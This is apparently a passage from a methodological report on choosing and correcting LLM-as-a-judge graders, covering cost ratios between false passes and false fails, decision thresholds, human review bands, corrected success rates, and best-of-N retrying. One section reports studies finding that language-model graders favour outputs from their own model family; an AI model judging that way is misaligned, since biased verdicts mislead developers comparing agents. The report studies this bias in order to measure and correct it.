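The break-even ratio is also uncertain because it depends on a difference of only 16 missed violations. If the two judges' errors were independent, a 95% interval for that difference would run from about 4 to 28, which alone would put the break-even ratio between about 2 and 15. Both judges marked the same responses, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower range. Even so, a team that puts its cost ratio at 5 or 6 has little reason to be confident that either judge is the better choice.

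Collot and colleagues give another example, a check of whether responses follow a required format, with 200 positives in 1,000 cases. One judge misses 150 positives and raises 20 false alarms, and the other misses 160 and raises none. Collot and colleagues rate the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is higher. If the positives are format violations, the first judge makes 10 fewer false passes but 20 more false fails, so its expected cost is lower only when a false pass costs more than twice as much as a false fail. Both judges miss at least three quarters of the positives, so neither would be much use as a filter.

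### The cost ratio behind each score

Choosing a grader by a single score implicitly sets a ratio between the cost of a false pass and the cost of a false fail. For accuracy the ratio is 1, because both kinds of error lower it by the same amount. Provost and Fawcett find it hard to imagine a domain where the two kinds matter equally.

For balanced accuracy, the ratio depends on the mix of outputs. One false pass lowers J by 1 ÷ (number of outputs that truly fail), and one false fail lowers it by 1 ÷ (number that truly pass). The implied cost ratio is therefore:

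number that truly pass ÷ number that truly fail = true success rate ÷ (1 − true success rate)

In the safety example this is 917 ÷ 83, or about 11. For other scores, the corresponding figure is the number of extra false fails that would lower the score as much as one extra false pass.

| Score | Implied cost ratio in the safety example | Judge with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 1 | B |
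| Cohen's kappa | about 3 | B |
| F1, with violations as the positive class | about 3.3 | B |
| Balanced accuracy, or J | about 11 | A |

B ranks higher on every score with an implied ratio below the break-even of 4, and A ranks higher on balanced accuracy, which has a ratio above 4. The rankings differ because the scores give different weights to a missed violation. At accuracy's ratio of 1, B costs 105 units and passing everything costs 83, so a team that considered the two errors equally bad would lower its costs by switching the judge off.

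Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived the result for J in medical testing. Researchers there had long used J to set cut-offs, assuming that it weighs both errors equally and doesn't involve the frequency of the disease. But J weighs them equally only when half the population is ill. When a quarter are ill, it counts one missed patient as heavily as three false alarms, and the ratio reverses when three quarters are ill. Smits finds it hard to believe that anyone's view of the two errors changes this way. An oncologist wouldn't judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

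The same objection applies to graders. If violations made up 1% of traffic, choosing by balanced accuracy would count a missed violation as heavily as 99 wrongly blocked responses. That could be right for some violations and badly wrong for others. Smits does not reject J altogether, because the ratio it implies is sometimes reasonable. When a disease is rare and a positive screening result only sends people to a doctor, missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. A ratio of 11 for a safety filter is defensible on similar grounds, but the team should base that choice on the consequences of each kind of error, not on the share of violations in a labelled set.

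### Cost-weighted kappa

Kappa can take a cost ratio too. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his coefficient to disagreements of different gravity, and Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, describe plain kappa as appropriate when all disagreements are equally serious. Helena Kraemer later developed a version for medical tests with a yes-or-no result. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, write it as:

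weighted kappa = (random loss − expected loss) ÷ random loss

The expected loss is the expected cost defined above. The random loss is the expected cost if the grader kept its pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. At a cost ratio of 5, L's expected loss is 420 units per 1,000 runs. A random grader that also passed 56% of the runs would make 280 false passes and 220 false fails, so the random loss is 1,620. L's weighted kappa is therefore (1,620 − 420) ÷ 1,620 = 0.74. For S, the random loss is 1,380 and weighted kappa is 0.87. Weighted kappa separates the two graders, whereas plain kappa is 0.80 for both.

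But the grader with the higher weighted kappa does not always have the lower cost, because each grader is compared with its own random loss. At a cost ratio of 3 in the safety example, A costs 193 units and B costs 177. A fails many more responses than B, so a random judge with A's pass rate would cost 380 units, compared with 326 for one with B's. A therefore saves a larger share of its random loss and has a weighted kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.46 for B. A team bears the cost of the errors its grader makes, so a comparison with a random judge it would never use shouldn't affect the choice.

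The size of this effect depends on J. If E is the expected cost per output in units of one false fail, r the cost ratio and t the true success rate, then:

weighted kappa = kJ ÷ (kJ + E), where k = (r + 1) × t × (1 − t)

When two graders have the same J, as L and S do, the one with the lower expected cost always has the higher weighted kappa. When J differs, weighted kappa favors the grader with the higher J more than expected cost does. In the safety example, A's weighted kappa overtakes B's at a ratio of about 1.9, but A's expected cost falls below B's only at 4. Smits likewise notes that the cut-off with the best weighted kappa may differ from the one with the lowest expected cost. Weighted kappa is reasonable for reporting agreement on a familiar scale, but expected cost is a better basis for choosing a grader and takes less arithmetic.

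### From a probability to a pass threshold

Some graders return a probability that the output truly passes, and the developer sets the threshold for a pass. The costs determine where that threshold should be, provided the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the outputs given a probability of 0.8 should truly pass.

Let p be the probability that an output truly passes, r the cost ratio, and the cost of a false fail one unit. Passing the output has an expected cost of r × (1 − p), because it does harm only if the output is bad. Failing it has an expected cost of p. Passing is cheaper when r × (1 − p) is less than p, which rearranges to:

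pass if p is greater than r ÷ (1 + r)

The threshold is 0.5 at a cost ratio of 1, 0.83 at a ratio of 5, and 0.17 at a ratio of 1/5. At a ratio of 5, the grader should therefore fail an output that has an 80% chance of being right. Elkan proves the general version, in which correct verdicts may also have costs or benefits, and shows that the four entries of a cost table affect the decision only through the threshold. Doctors have long reasoned in the same way. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that patients with similar probabilities of disease can need opposite treatment because the costs of error differ.

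The threshold can vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that approves or refuses card payments. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. For a $100 payment, this gives a cost ratio of about 5.5 and a threshold of 0.85. For $1,000, the ratio is 25.5 and the threshold is 0.96. Likewise, if an agent issues refunds, a grader that applies one threshold to all of them will be too strict on small refunds or too lenient on large ones.

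A probability that is calibrated on one set of outputs is usually wrong on a set with a different true success rate. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The developer multiplies each output's odds by the odds of success in the new setting and divides by the odds of success in the old one. For example, a probability of 0.8 from a balanced set corresponds to odds of 4. If 90% of outputs in the new setting are truly successful, the odds become 36 and the probability rises to 0.97. If only 10% are, the probability falls to 0.31. With a cost ratio of 5, the output would pass in the first case and fail in the second. The correction assumes that the grader's scores for good outputs have the same distribution in both settings, and that its scores for bad outputs do too.

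A language model's stated confidence may not be calibrated, but it may still rank outputs roughly correctly. If it does, a developer can try different thresholds on labelled runs and keep the one with the lowest expected cost. Elkan recommends this for a family of simple classifiers whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but whose rankings are mostly sound.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the options that such a grader offers. If a pass is the positive class, each threshold becomes a point with the false-pass rate on the horizontal axis and the share of true passes that the grader passes on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. Provost and Fawcett show that points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope in this report's terms is:

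cost ratio × (1 − true success rate) ÷ true success rate

The best threshold is where the curve has this slope. Lowering the threshold further would accept more good work, but the added false passes would cost more than that work is worth. For a calibrated grader, the best threshold is r ÷ (1 + r).

On such a plot, moving from S to L raises both the false-pass rate and the share of good runs accepted by 12 percentage points, which is a slope of 1. With a cost ratio of 5 and a true success rate of 50%, the equal-cost lines have a slope of 5, so the move raises expected cost. With the same cost ratio and a true success rate of 90%, their slope is 0.56, so the move lowers expected cost, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

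Collot and colleagues advise setting the threshold where J is highest, which is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. This implies a cost ratio r of t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the true success rate. For a calibrated grader, the threshold r ÷ (1 + r) then equals t, so the grader passes an output only if it is more likely than average to be good. In the safety example, it would block a response with a 90% chance of being harmless, because 91.7% of all responses are harmless.

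### Human review as a third option

A developer can have a person review some outputs instead of accepting the grader's verdict on every one. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition program should decline to decide, and the same reasoning shows when to send an agent's work for review. Suppose a false pass costs 5, a false fail costs 1, a review costs 0.5, and the reviewer is always right.

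| Probability that the output truly passes | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | pass |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | review |
| 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | review |
| 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | fail |

Passing an output has a lower expected cost than review when 5 × (1 − p) is below 0.5, so the grader should pass outputs whose probability of being good, p, is above 0.9. Failing has a lower expected cost than review when p is below 0.5. A person should review outputs between 0.5 and 0.9. Without review, the pass threshold would be 0.83. Most of the review band is below that threshold because the high cost of a false pass would otherwise make the grader reject many good outputs. If a review cost more than 0.83 units, the band would disappear.

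The gain from review depends on how reliable the reviewers are. If they wrongly pass 10% of bad outputs and wrongly fail 10% of good ones, the band in this example shrinks to between about 0.71 and 0.87.

Even if a grader returns only pass or fail, the share of its passes that are wrong can show whether people should review them. On the original 1,000 runs, 14.3% of L's passes are wrong, so accepting a pass costs 5 × 0.143 = 0.71 on average. A review costs only 0.5, so it is worth having a person check all 560 of L's passes. The reviews cost 280 units and the 20 false fails add 20, so if the reviewers make no mistakes, the total falls from 420 to 300. Accepting one of S's passes costs only 0.23 on average, so review isn't worthwhile. S without review costs 180 units, which is less than L with review.

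The more expensive check could also be a stronger grader. The calculation would be the same, except that it would also have to include that grader's error rates. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly accepts high-confidence verdicts and escalates low-confidence ones.

### Which error costs more in which use

When an agent's work is released without further checks after passing the grader, a false pass usually costs more than a false fail. Faulty code goes into the product or a customer receives the wrong refund, and someone has to discover the damage before it can be repaired. A false fail typically requires another attempt or some of an employee's time.

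If a person checks everything the grader passes, a false fail can become the more costly error, even with the same agent and tasks. A false pass then wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, while a false fail discards good work that nobody will review. In medicine, Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad similarly give more weight to missed disease in a screening test, whose positive results lead to further examination, and more weight to false alarms in the final test before a risky operation. The cost ratio therefore depends on what happens after the verdict, so a team that adds or removes a human check should recalculate it.

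In tests for dangerous capabilities, false fails do more harm than false passes, which is the reverse of the usual order. In such a test, the agent attempts something harmful, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and a pass means that it succeeded. A false fail makes the system appear less dangerous than it is, so a developer might release it with too few safeguards. A false pass overstates the danger and can lead to needless restrictions, but people can usually correct it by reading the transcript of the supposed success. In a safety filter, a pass means that a response is harmless, so overlooking danger is a false pass. Someone who carries a preference for strict graders over from safety filters to dangerous-capability tests will therefore favour false fails, the more harmful error in those tests.

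A lenient grader is still not always the right choice for these tests, because dangerous successes may be rare. If an agent succeeds in 30 of 1,000 attempts, L would make about 155 false passes and one false fail, while S would make about 39 false passes and five false fails. L has the lower expected cost only if a false fail costs more than 32 times as much as a false pass. That is plausible if a false pass only means that someone reads a transcript, but much less so if each false pass is counted in a published success rate without review.

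Adding up a fixed cost per error also fits these tests less well than it fits the release of an agent's work, because the cost of a false fail in these tests is highest when successes are rarest. If the agent succeeds 30 times, missing five successes won't change the conclusion that it has the capability. If it succeeds only once, a false fail reverses that conclusion, and S has a 16% chance of missing the success, compared with 4% for L.

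### When nobody knows the costs

Teams seldom know what their errors cost. Provost and Fawcett start from the fact that costs and class shares are rarely known precisely and change over time. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single cost estimate, but not to prefer accuracy or balanced accuracy, which implicitly fix the ratio between the two costs. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* points out that different metrics represent expected losses under different assumptions about how the classifier will operate. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* says of medical tests that deciding which error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one.

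A break-even ratio makes that decision easier. To choose between judges A and B, a team only needs to know whether a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a wrongly blocked response. Many people could answer that, though few could give an exact ratio. Smits goes further and argues that it is enough to know which error is worse. That is true for L and S when half of the runs succeed, because their break-even ratio is then 1, but not for the safety judges. Two teams could agree that a missed violation is worse, but if one considers it twice as bad and the other ten times as bad, they should choose different judges.

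If the team can give only a range of ratios, it can use their average, because expected cost rises linearly with the cost ratio when the cost of a false fail is fixed. Suppose a team thinks ratios of 2, 5 and 20 are equally likely. The average is 9, at which A costs 313 units and B costs 393. A is the better choice, even though B would cost less if the ratio were 2.

Drummond and Holte designed cost curves for cases where the true success rate is uncertain as well. They combine both unknowns into one quantity, which for graders is:

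w = r × (1 − t) ÷ [r × (1 − t) + t]

This is the share of the greatest possible cost that would come from false passes, if the grader got every verdict wrong. It runs from 0, where only false fails matter, to 1, where only false passes matter. The grader's cost, as a share of that greatest possible cost, is:

w × (false-pass rate) + (1 − w) × (false-fail rate)

Each grader plots against w as a straight line that starts at its false-fail rate and ends at its false-pass rate. L's line rises from 0.04 to 0.16, S's falls from 0.16 to 0.04, and they cross at 0.5. In the safety example, B's line rises from 0.075 to 0.434, A's rises from 0.145 to 0.241, and they cross at about 0.27. B has the lower expected cost to the left of that point, and A to the right. The crossing doesn't move if the violation rate changes, so a team can draw the lines once and move along the axis as it learns more about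 its traffic or its costs. The plot doesn't show how much money the errors will cost, since that requires actual prices.

Passing everything and failing everything also appear on the plot, as the two diagonals, so it is easy to see when a grader is worse than no grader. Drummond and Holte show how easily researchers can miss this without the plot. They approximately reproduced part of an earlier study comparing ways to make classifiers sensitive to costs, with cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. On the dataset they examined, at ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, none of the classifiers beat the better of the two trivial rules, which put every case in the same class.

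A team can rule out some graders before estimating its cost ratio. Grader M, with a false-pass rate of 12% and a false-fail rate of 12%, makes fewer false passes than L and fewer false fails than S, but either L or S always has a lower expected cost. When half of the runs succeed, M has a lower expected cost than L only at cost ratios above 2, and a lower expected cost than S only at ratios below 0.5. No ratio meets both conditions. Provost and Fawcett show that the same is true of any grader whose point on the ROC plot lies below the line joining two others. With a dozen candidate graders, this test may leave only three or four, and the team then needs to estimate its cost ratio only well enough to choose among those.

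## Counting verdicts to estimate and compare success rates

Leaderboard developers count each agent's passes and publish the share of runs passed as its success rate. Nobody acts on a single verdict, so errors do harm only if they distort that share or put the agents in the wrong order. A false pass and a false fail among the same agent's runs cancel out. The choice between graders therefore depends on how their two error rates together change the count, rather than on the cost ratio.

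### From the true success rate to the observed pass rate

A grader passes an output either because the output is good and the grader recognises it, or because it is bad and the grader misses the fault. The share of outputs it passes is therefore:

observed pass rate = (true success rate) × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true success rate) × (false-pass rate)

For an agent that truly succeeds in 50% of its runs, the lenient grader L gives 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 56%. The strict grader S gives 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 44%. Collecting the terms that contain the true success rate gives a shorter form:

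observed pass rate = false-pass rate + J × true success rate

This is a straight line. Under L, it is at 16% for an agent that always fails and 96% for one that always succeeds. Under S, those values are 4% and 84%.

A lenient grader can underestimate a strong agent's success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false passes and false fails cancel when the true success rate equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it. For L the point is 80%, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 88%. For S the point is 20%.

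Scores from different graders are not comparable without a correction. If a leaderboard replaces grader L with grader S, an old agent that truly succeeds 50% of the time keeps its score of 56% from L, while a new agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 52% from S.

### Differences between agents shrink by a factor of J

If the same grader marks both agents and its error rates are the same for both, the false-pass rate appears in both scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

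observed difference = J × true difference

| Grader | Agent that truly succeeds 50% of the time | Agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 56% | 64% | 8 points |
| S | 44% | 52% | 8 points |

Collot and colleagues derive this result and base their argument for J on it. With enough runs, any grader with a J above zero ranks the agents correctly, whether it is lenient or strict. A grader with a J of zero gives every agent the same expected score, and one with a negative J reverses the ranking. Balanced accuracy is J on a different scale, so it ranks graders in the same order.

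The size of J matters because the number of runs is limited. If J is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the 10-point lead appears as 4 points instead of 8, while the random variation in the scores stays about the same. Detecting the lead then takes about four times as many runs.

The direction of a grader's errors has little effect on how well it can tell two agents apart when they succeed about half the time, but it matters when they rarely succeed. Suppose two agents truly succeed in 2% and 6% of their runs. Both graders show a difference of 3.2 points, but L passes about 19% of all runs, and most of those passes are false and add random variation. With 1,000 runs of each agent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points for L and 2.3 points for S, so only S can tell the agents apart. L is better at this when agents almost always succeed.

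The phi coefficient captures this effect. To detect a small difference, a developer needs about 1 ÷ phi² times as many independent runs as with a perfect grader, where phi is calculated at the agents' true success rate. The factor is 1.5 for both L and S at a 50% success rate, but 6.3 for L and 2.7 for S at 4%. J is therefore a good first guide for comparing agents, but the grader with the higher J isn't always better. Safety judge B, for example, has a lower J than judge A but compares models slightly better when fewer than about 7% of responses are violations.

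### A simulation of choosing graders by their scores

Collot and colleagues also tested how well different scores identify the best grader for ranking models. In each of 100,000 simulated scenarios, they created five models, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three graders with random error rates. The best grader was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then scored the graders on a separate labelled set and checked whether the grader with the highest score was also the best at ranking.

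| Score used to choose the grader | Chose the best grader | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Raw accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Choosing at random would pick the best of three graders a third of the time. Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when violations were rare in the labelled set. Raw accuracy's loss more than doubled when violations fell from 30–70% of the set to 0.5–5%.

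The order of the four scores is more believable than the gaps between them. The graders' detection and false-alarm rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of the graders were worse than chance, and in one scenario in eight all three were. Developers would normally discard such graders, but choosing by raw accuracy can select them when violations are rare, because graders that flag very little then score well. So part of raw accuracy's deficit probably comes from choices few developers would face.

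The paper also reports its sample sizes inconsistently. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The difference matters because smaller samples make the best grader harder to identify.

### Correcting the raw score

If a developer only wants a ranking and the error rates are the same for every agent, the raw scores are enough. A claim about how often an agent succeeds needs a correction, which comes from solving the observed-rate equation for the true success rate:

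estimated true success rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ J

L's score of 56% becomes (0.56 − 0.16) ÷ 0.8 = 50%, and S's score of 44% becomes (0.44 − 0.04) ÷ 0.8 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave this correction for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. The formula is undefined when J is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test carries no information about how common a condition is if people with and without the condition are equally likely to test positive. The formula can also return impossible values. If L passed only 14% of an agent's runs, the estimate would be −2.5%, which Lee and colleagues' published code would report as zero.

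Dividing by J restores the true difference between agents but also magnifies the random error. Developers estimate the two error rates from labelled outputs, so those estimates add uncertainty of their own. Let t be the true success rate, g the observed pass rate, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. With n graded runs, plus a separate labelled set with m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

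[g(1 − g) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₀ + t² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

The table applies this to an agent that succeeds half the time, with 1,000 graded runs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind.

| False-pass and false-fail rates | J | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 0.8 | ±6.5 points |
| 20% each | 0.6 | ±10.6 points |
| 30% each | 0.4 | ±17.7 points |
| 40% each | 0.2 | ±37.3 points |

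Having people label 200 of the agent's runs, without a grader, would give a margin of ±6.9 points. Only the best of these four graders improves on that, and only slightly.

Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) work out when a corrected grader is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. With a large labelled set and unlimited graded runs, L meets this condition when the true success rate is between about 23% and 92%, and S when it is between about 8% and 77%. A grader whose two error rates are equal and above about 15% doesn't help at any success rate.

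### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues first simulated a grader with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 labelled ones. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 true success rates. At all but a few of those rates, confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

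The researchers then used data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used human votes on 10% of the pairs to correct its estimates of six models' win rates. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the average error for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

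None of the seven graders tested on this benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, so a grader's value depends on the task as well as the model.

Unlike some alternatives, the correction works even when the labelled set has a different success rate from the outputs under test. Suppose a developer labels outputs from an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and finds that L's score is 6 points too high. For an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time, L's score is 88%. Subtracting 6 points would give 82%, increasing the error from 2 points to 8. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the true rate, (0.88 − 0.16) ÷ 0.8 = 90%.

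Subtracting the average error in this way is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. Having humans label a random sample of the same agent's outputs avoids the problem, but a developer then needs new labels for every agent.

### Limiting the error rates when labels are scarce

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far off, which makes the corrected score inaccurate too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to reduce this problem. The method searches for the failure rate and the two grader error rates that together make all the observed human and grader labels most probable. It only considers error rates inside a 75% credible interval computed from the labelled outputs. This interval is wide when there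 are few labels and narrows as more are added.

The limits make the estimate steadier but can bias it, because the real error rate may lie outside them. Shen and colleagues prove that when fixed limits are slightly wrong, the bias remains however much data is collected, so an unconstrained method eventually does better. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-fail rate distorts the estimate most, because that rate applies to nearly all the outputs.

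One test estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, and another estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the strongest alternatives. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group achieved reductions of up to about 23% in the first test and more than 30% in the second when labels were scarce.

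A 9% reduction is modest, about what 10% more human labels would achieve. The larger gain came from recognising that a grader's error rates vary between groups of outputs. When errors depend on something visible, such as response length, Lee and colleagues similarly suggest correcting each group separately and then averaging the results.

### When error rates differ between agents

The comparison result and the shared correction both assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every agent's outputs. If it doesn't, a worse agent can score higher. Suppose agent X truly succeeds 50% of the time and agent Y 55%, and L grades both. L has its usual error rates on Y's runs, but its false-pass rate on X's runs is 26% instead of 16%.

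| | True success rate | False-pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 50% | 26% | 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.26 = 61% |
| Agent Y | 55% | 16% | 0.55 × 0.96 + 0.45 × 0.16 = 60% |

When only the false-pass rates differ and the grader is more lenient towards the worse agent, the order reverses if:

J × true lead < (difference in false-pass rates) × (worse agent's failure rate)

Here, J is measured on the better agent's outputs. If L's false-pass rate is 10 points higher for the worse agent, that difference can cancel a lead of up to 6.25 points when the worse agent succeeds 50% of the time. The limit rises to 10 points when the worse agent succeeds 20% of the time, because more of its runs are failures that L might pass, and falls to 1.25 points at 90%. More runs don't help, since they only narrow the interval around the wrong difference.

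Correcting both scores with Y's error rates gives 56.25% for X and 55% for Y, which widens X's false lead from 1 point to 1.25. Using X's own error rates for X's score gives the correct estimate, (0.61 − 0.26) ÷ 0.70 = 50%, but requires labelled outputs from X.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger reversal in real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the grader. Its figures are medians over many resamples of the data, so subtracting one from another doesn't always give exactly the difference shown.

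| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| False-pass rate | 65.2% | 60.5% | |
| False-fail rate | 25.4% | 1.2% | |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

The raw scores put Gemma, the better model, well behind, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. The 95% interval after that correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so readers would not have known from it that the sign was wrong. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false lead, but the interval widened to between −64 and +53 points because J for Gemma was only 0.09. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

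Mistral Large passed more than 60% of the reasoning that led to wrong answers, so few developers would trust it here anyway. The mathematics results are more worrying because the graders were better, with J between 0.40 and 0.67. The two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but Gemma's raw score was 4.6 points lower under one grader and 3.8 points lower under the other. The shared correction increased these gaps to 8.9 and 5.7 points, and the intervals for all four gaps excluded zero.

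Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates and J for each model, as well as the difference in J with its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, developers should not correct both models with the same error rates. Using the same rates can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, as he acknowledges and the mathematics results confirm. For example, L and S both have a J of 0.80. If a grader had L's error rates on one agent and S's on another, the difference in J would be zero, but the agents would score 56% and 44% even if both had a true success rate of 50%. Comparing the false-pass rates and the false-fail rates separately would reveal the problem.

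### Graders that favour their own model family

One likely source of unequal error rates is self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs more highly than other graders do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models that answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. All eight favoured their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher, out of eight, than the other graders did. The quality of the answers, their order and explicit knowledge of who wrote them did not explain the effect.

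*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks with images. It also found signs of preference within a model family. Among the Qwen-based models, nine of the 12 pairings of a grader with a related model showed a positive bias.

Not every model favours its own outputs, though. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B rated its own outputs more harshly. Many of the effects were small, but they could change rankings because all the models had high scores.

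A grader that gives high scores to models from its own family may be biased, or those models may simply be good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates these explanations by holding the candidate fixed and comparing how much graders from the same family support it with how much other graders do.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives numbers for such a comparison. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both graded agents that explain how parts of a neural network work.

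| Measure | Grader | GPT-based agent | Gemini-based agent | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Description quality | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Description quality | Gemini 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The study reports no consistent advantage for a grader's own family, and the description scores support this. But on task accuracy, each grader gave its own family's agent 5 or 6 points more than the other grader did. Both graders ranked the agents in the same order because the agents' scores were far apart, but Gemini's lead was nearly twice as large with one grader as with the other. On a leaderboard where the top agents are 2 points apart, a shift of that size could change which agent ranks first.

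These studies measure ranks and scores, not false passes, so they don't show how much a pass/fail grader's error rates differ between families. Developers can measure that with human labels on a sample from each agent. Collot and colleagues accept that if a grader has such biases, they may distort its estimates regardless of the metric used to choose it.

A cheaper precaution is to pass an output only if two graders from different families both pass it. The study of neural-network explanations did something similar by using the lower of the two scores for each example. Suppose two graders have L's error rates, except one has a false-pass rate of 26% on its own family's work. If their errors were independent, they would both pass 4.2% of that family's bad outputs and 2.6% of everyone else's, so the 10-point difference would shrink to 1.6 points. The false-fail rate would rise from 4% to 7.8%.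 But graders often miss the same failures, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

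## Using verdicts to select answers and train agents

False passes and false fails no longer cancel out when someone uses the outputs that passed. An agent may retry a task until one of its attempts passes. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N attempts and the grader chooses which one to submit. A developer may filter runs for fine-tuning by keeping those that passed and training the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each pass and becomes more likely to produce similar outputs.

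### Pass precision when successes are rare

Someone who uses only the passed outputs cares most about how many of them are right, which is the pass precision. Let t be the true success rate, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. The grader correctly passes a share t(1 − b) of all outputs and wrongly passes a share (1 − t)a, so:

pass precision = t(1 − b) ÷ [t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a]

| True success rate | L: pass precision | S: pass precision |
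|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 98.2% | 99.5% |

L and S have the same J, but on tasks that the agent solves 10% of the time, most of L's passes are wrong and most of S's are right. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent succeeded by (1 − b) ÷ a, which is 6 for L and 21 for S. This factor depends far more on false passes than on false fails. Eliminating S's false fails would raise it from 21 to 25, while halving S's false-pass rate to 2% would raise it to 42.

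### Retrying until an output passes

If the agent retries until an attempt passes, the answer it submits is as likely to be right as any other passing answer. On the tasks with a 10% success rate, L passes 24% of attempts and S passes 12%, so the agent needs on average about 4.2 attempts to get a pass from L and 8.3 to get one from S. The table shows what happens when the number of attempts is limited, assuming they are independent.

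| Attempts allowed | L: right / wrong / no answer | S: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 14% / 76% | 8% / 4% / 88% |
| 4 | 27% / 40% / 33% | 28% / 12% / 60% |
| 10 | 37% / 56% / 6% | 51% / 22% / 28% |
| Unlimited | 40% / 60% / 0% | 70% / 30% / 0% |

False passes limit the quality of the answers, and false fails waste compute. The agent needs twice as many attempts to get a pass with S as with L, but many of L's passes are for wrong answers. Per right answer, the agent needs 11.9 attempts with S and 10.4 with L.

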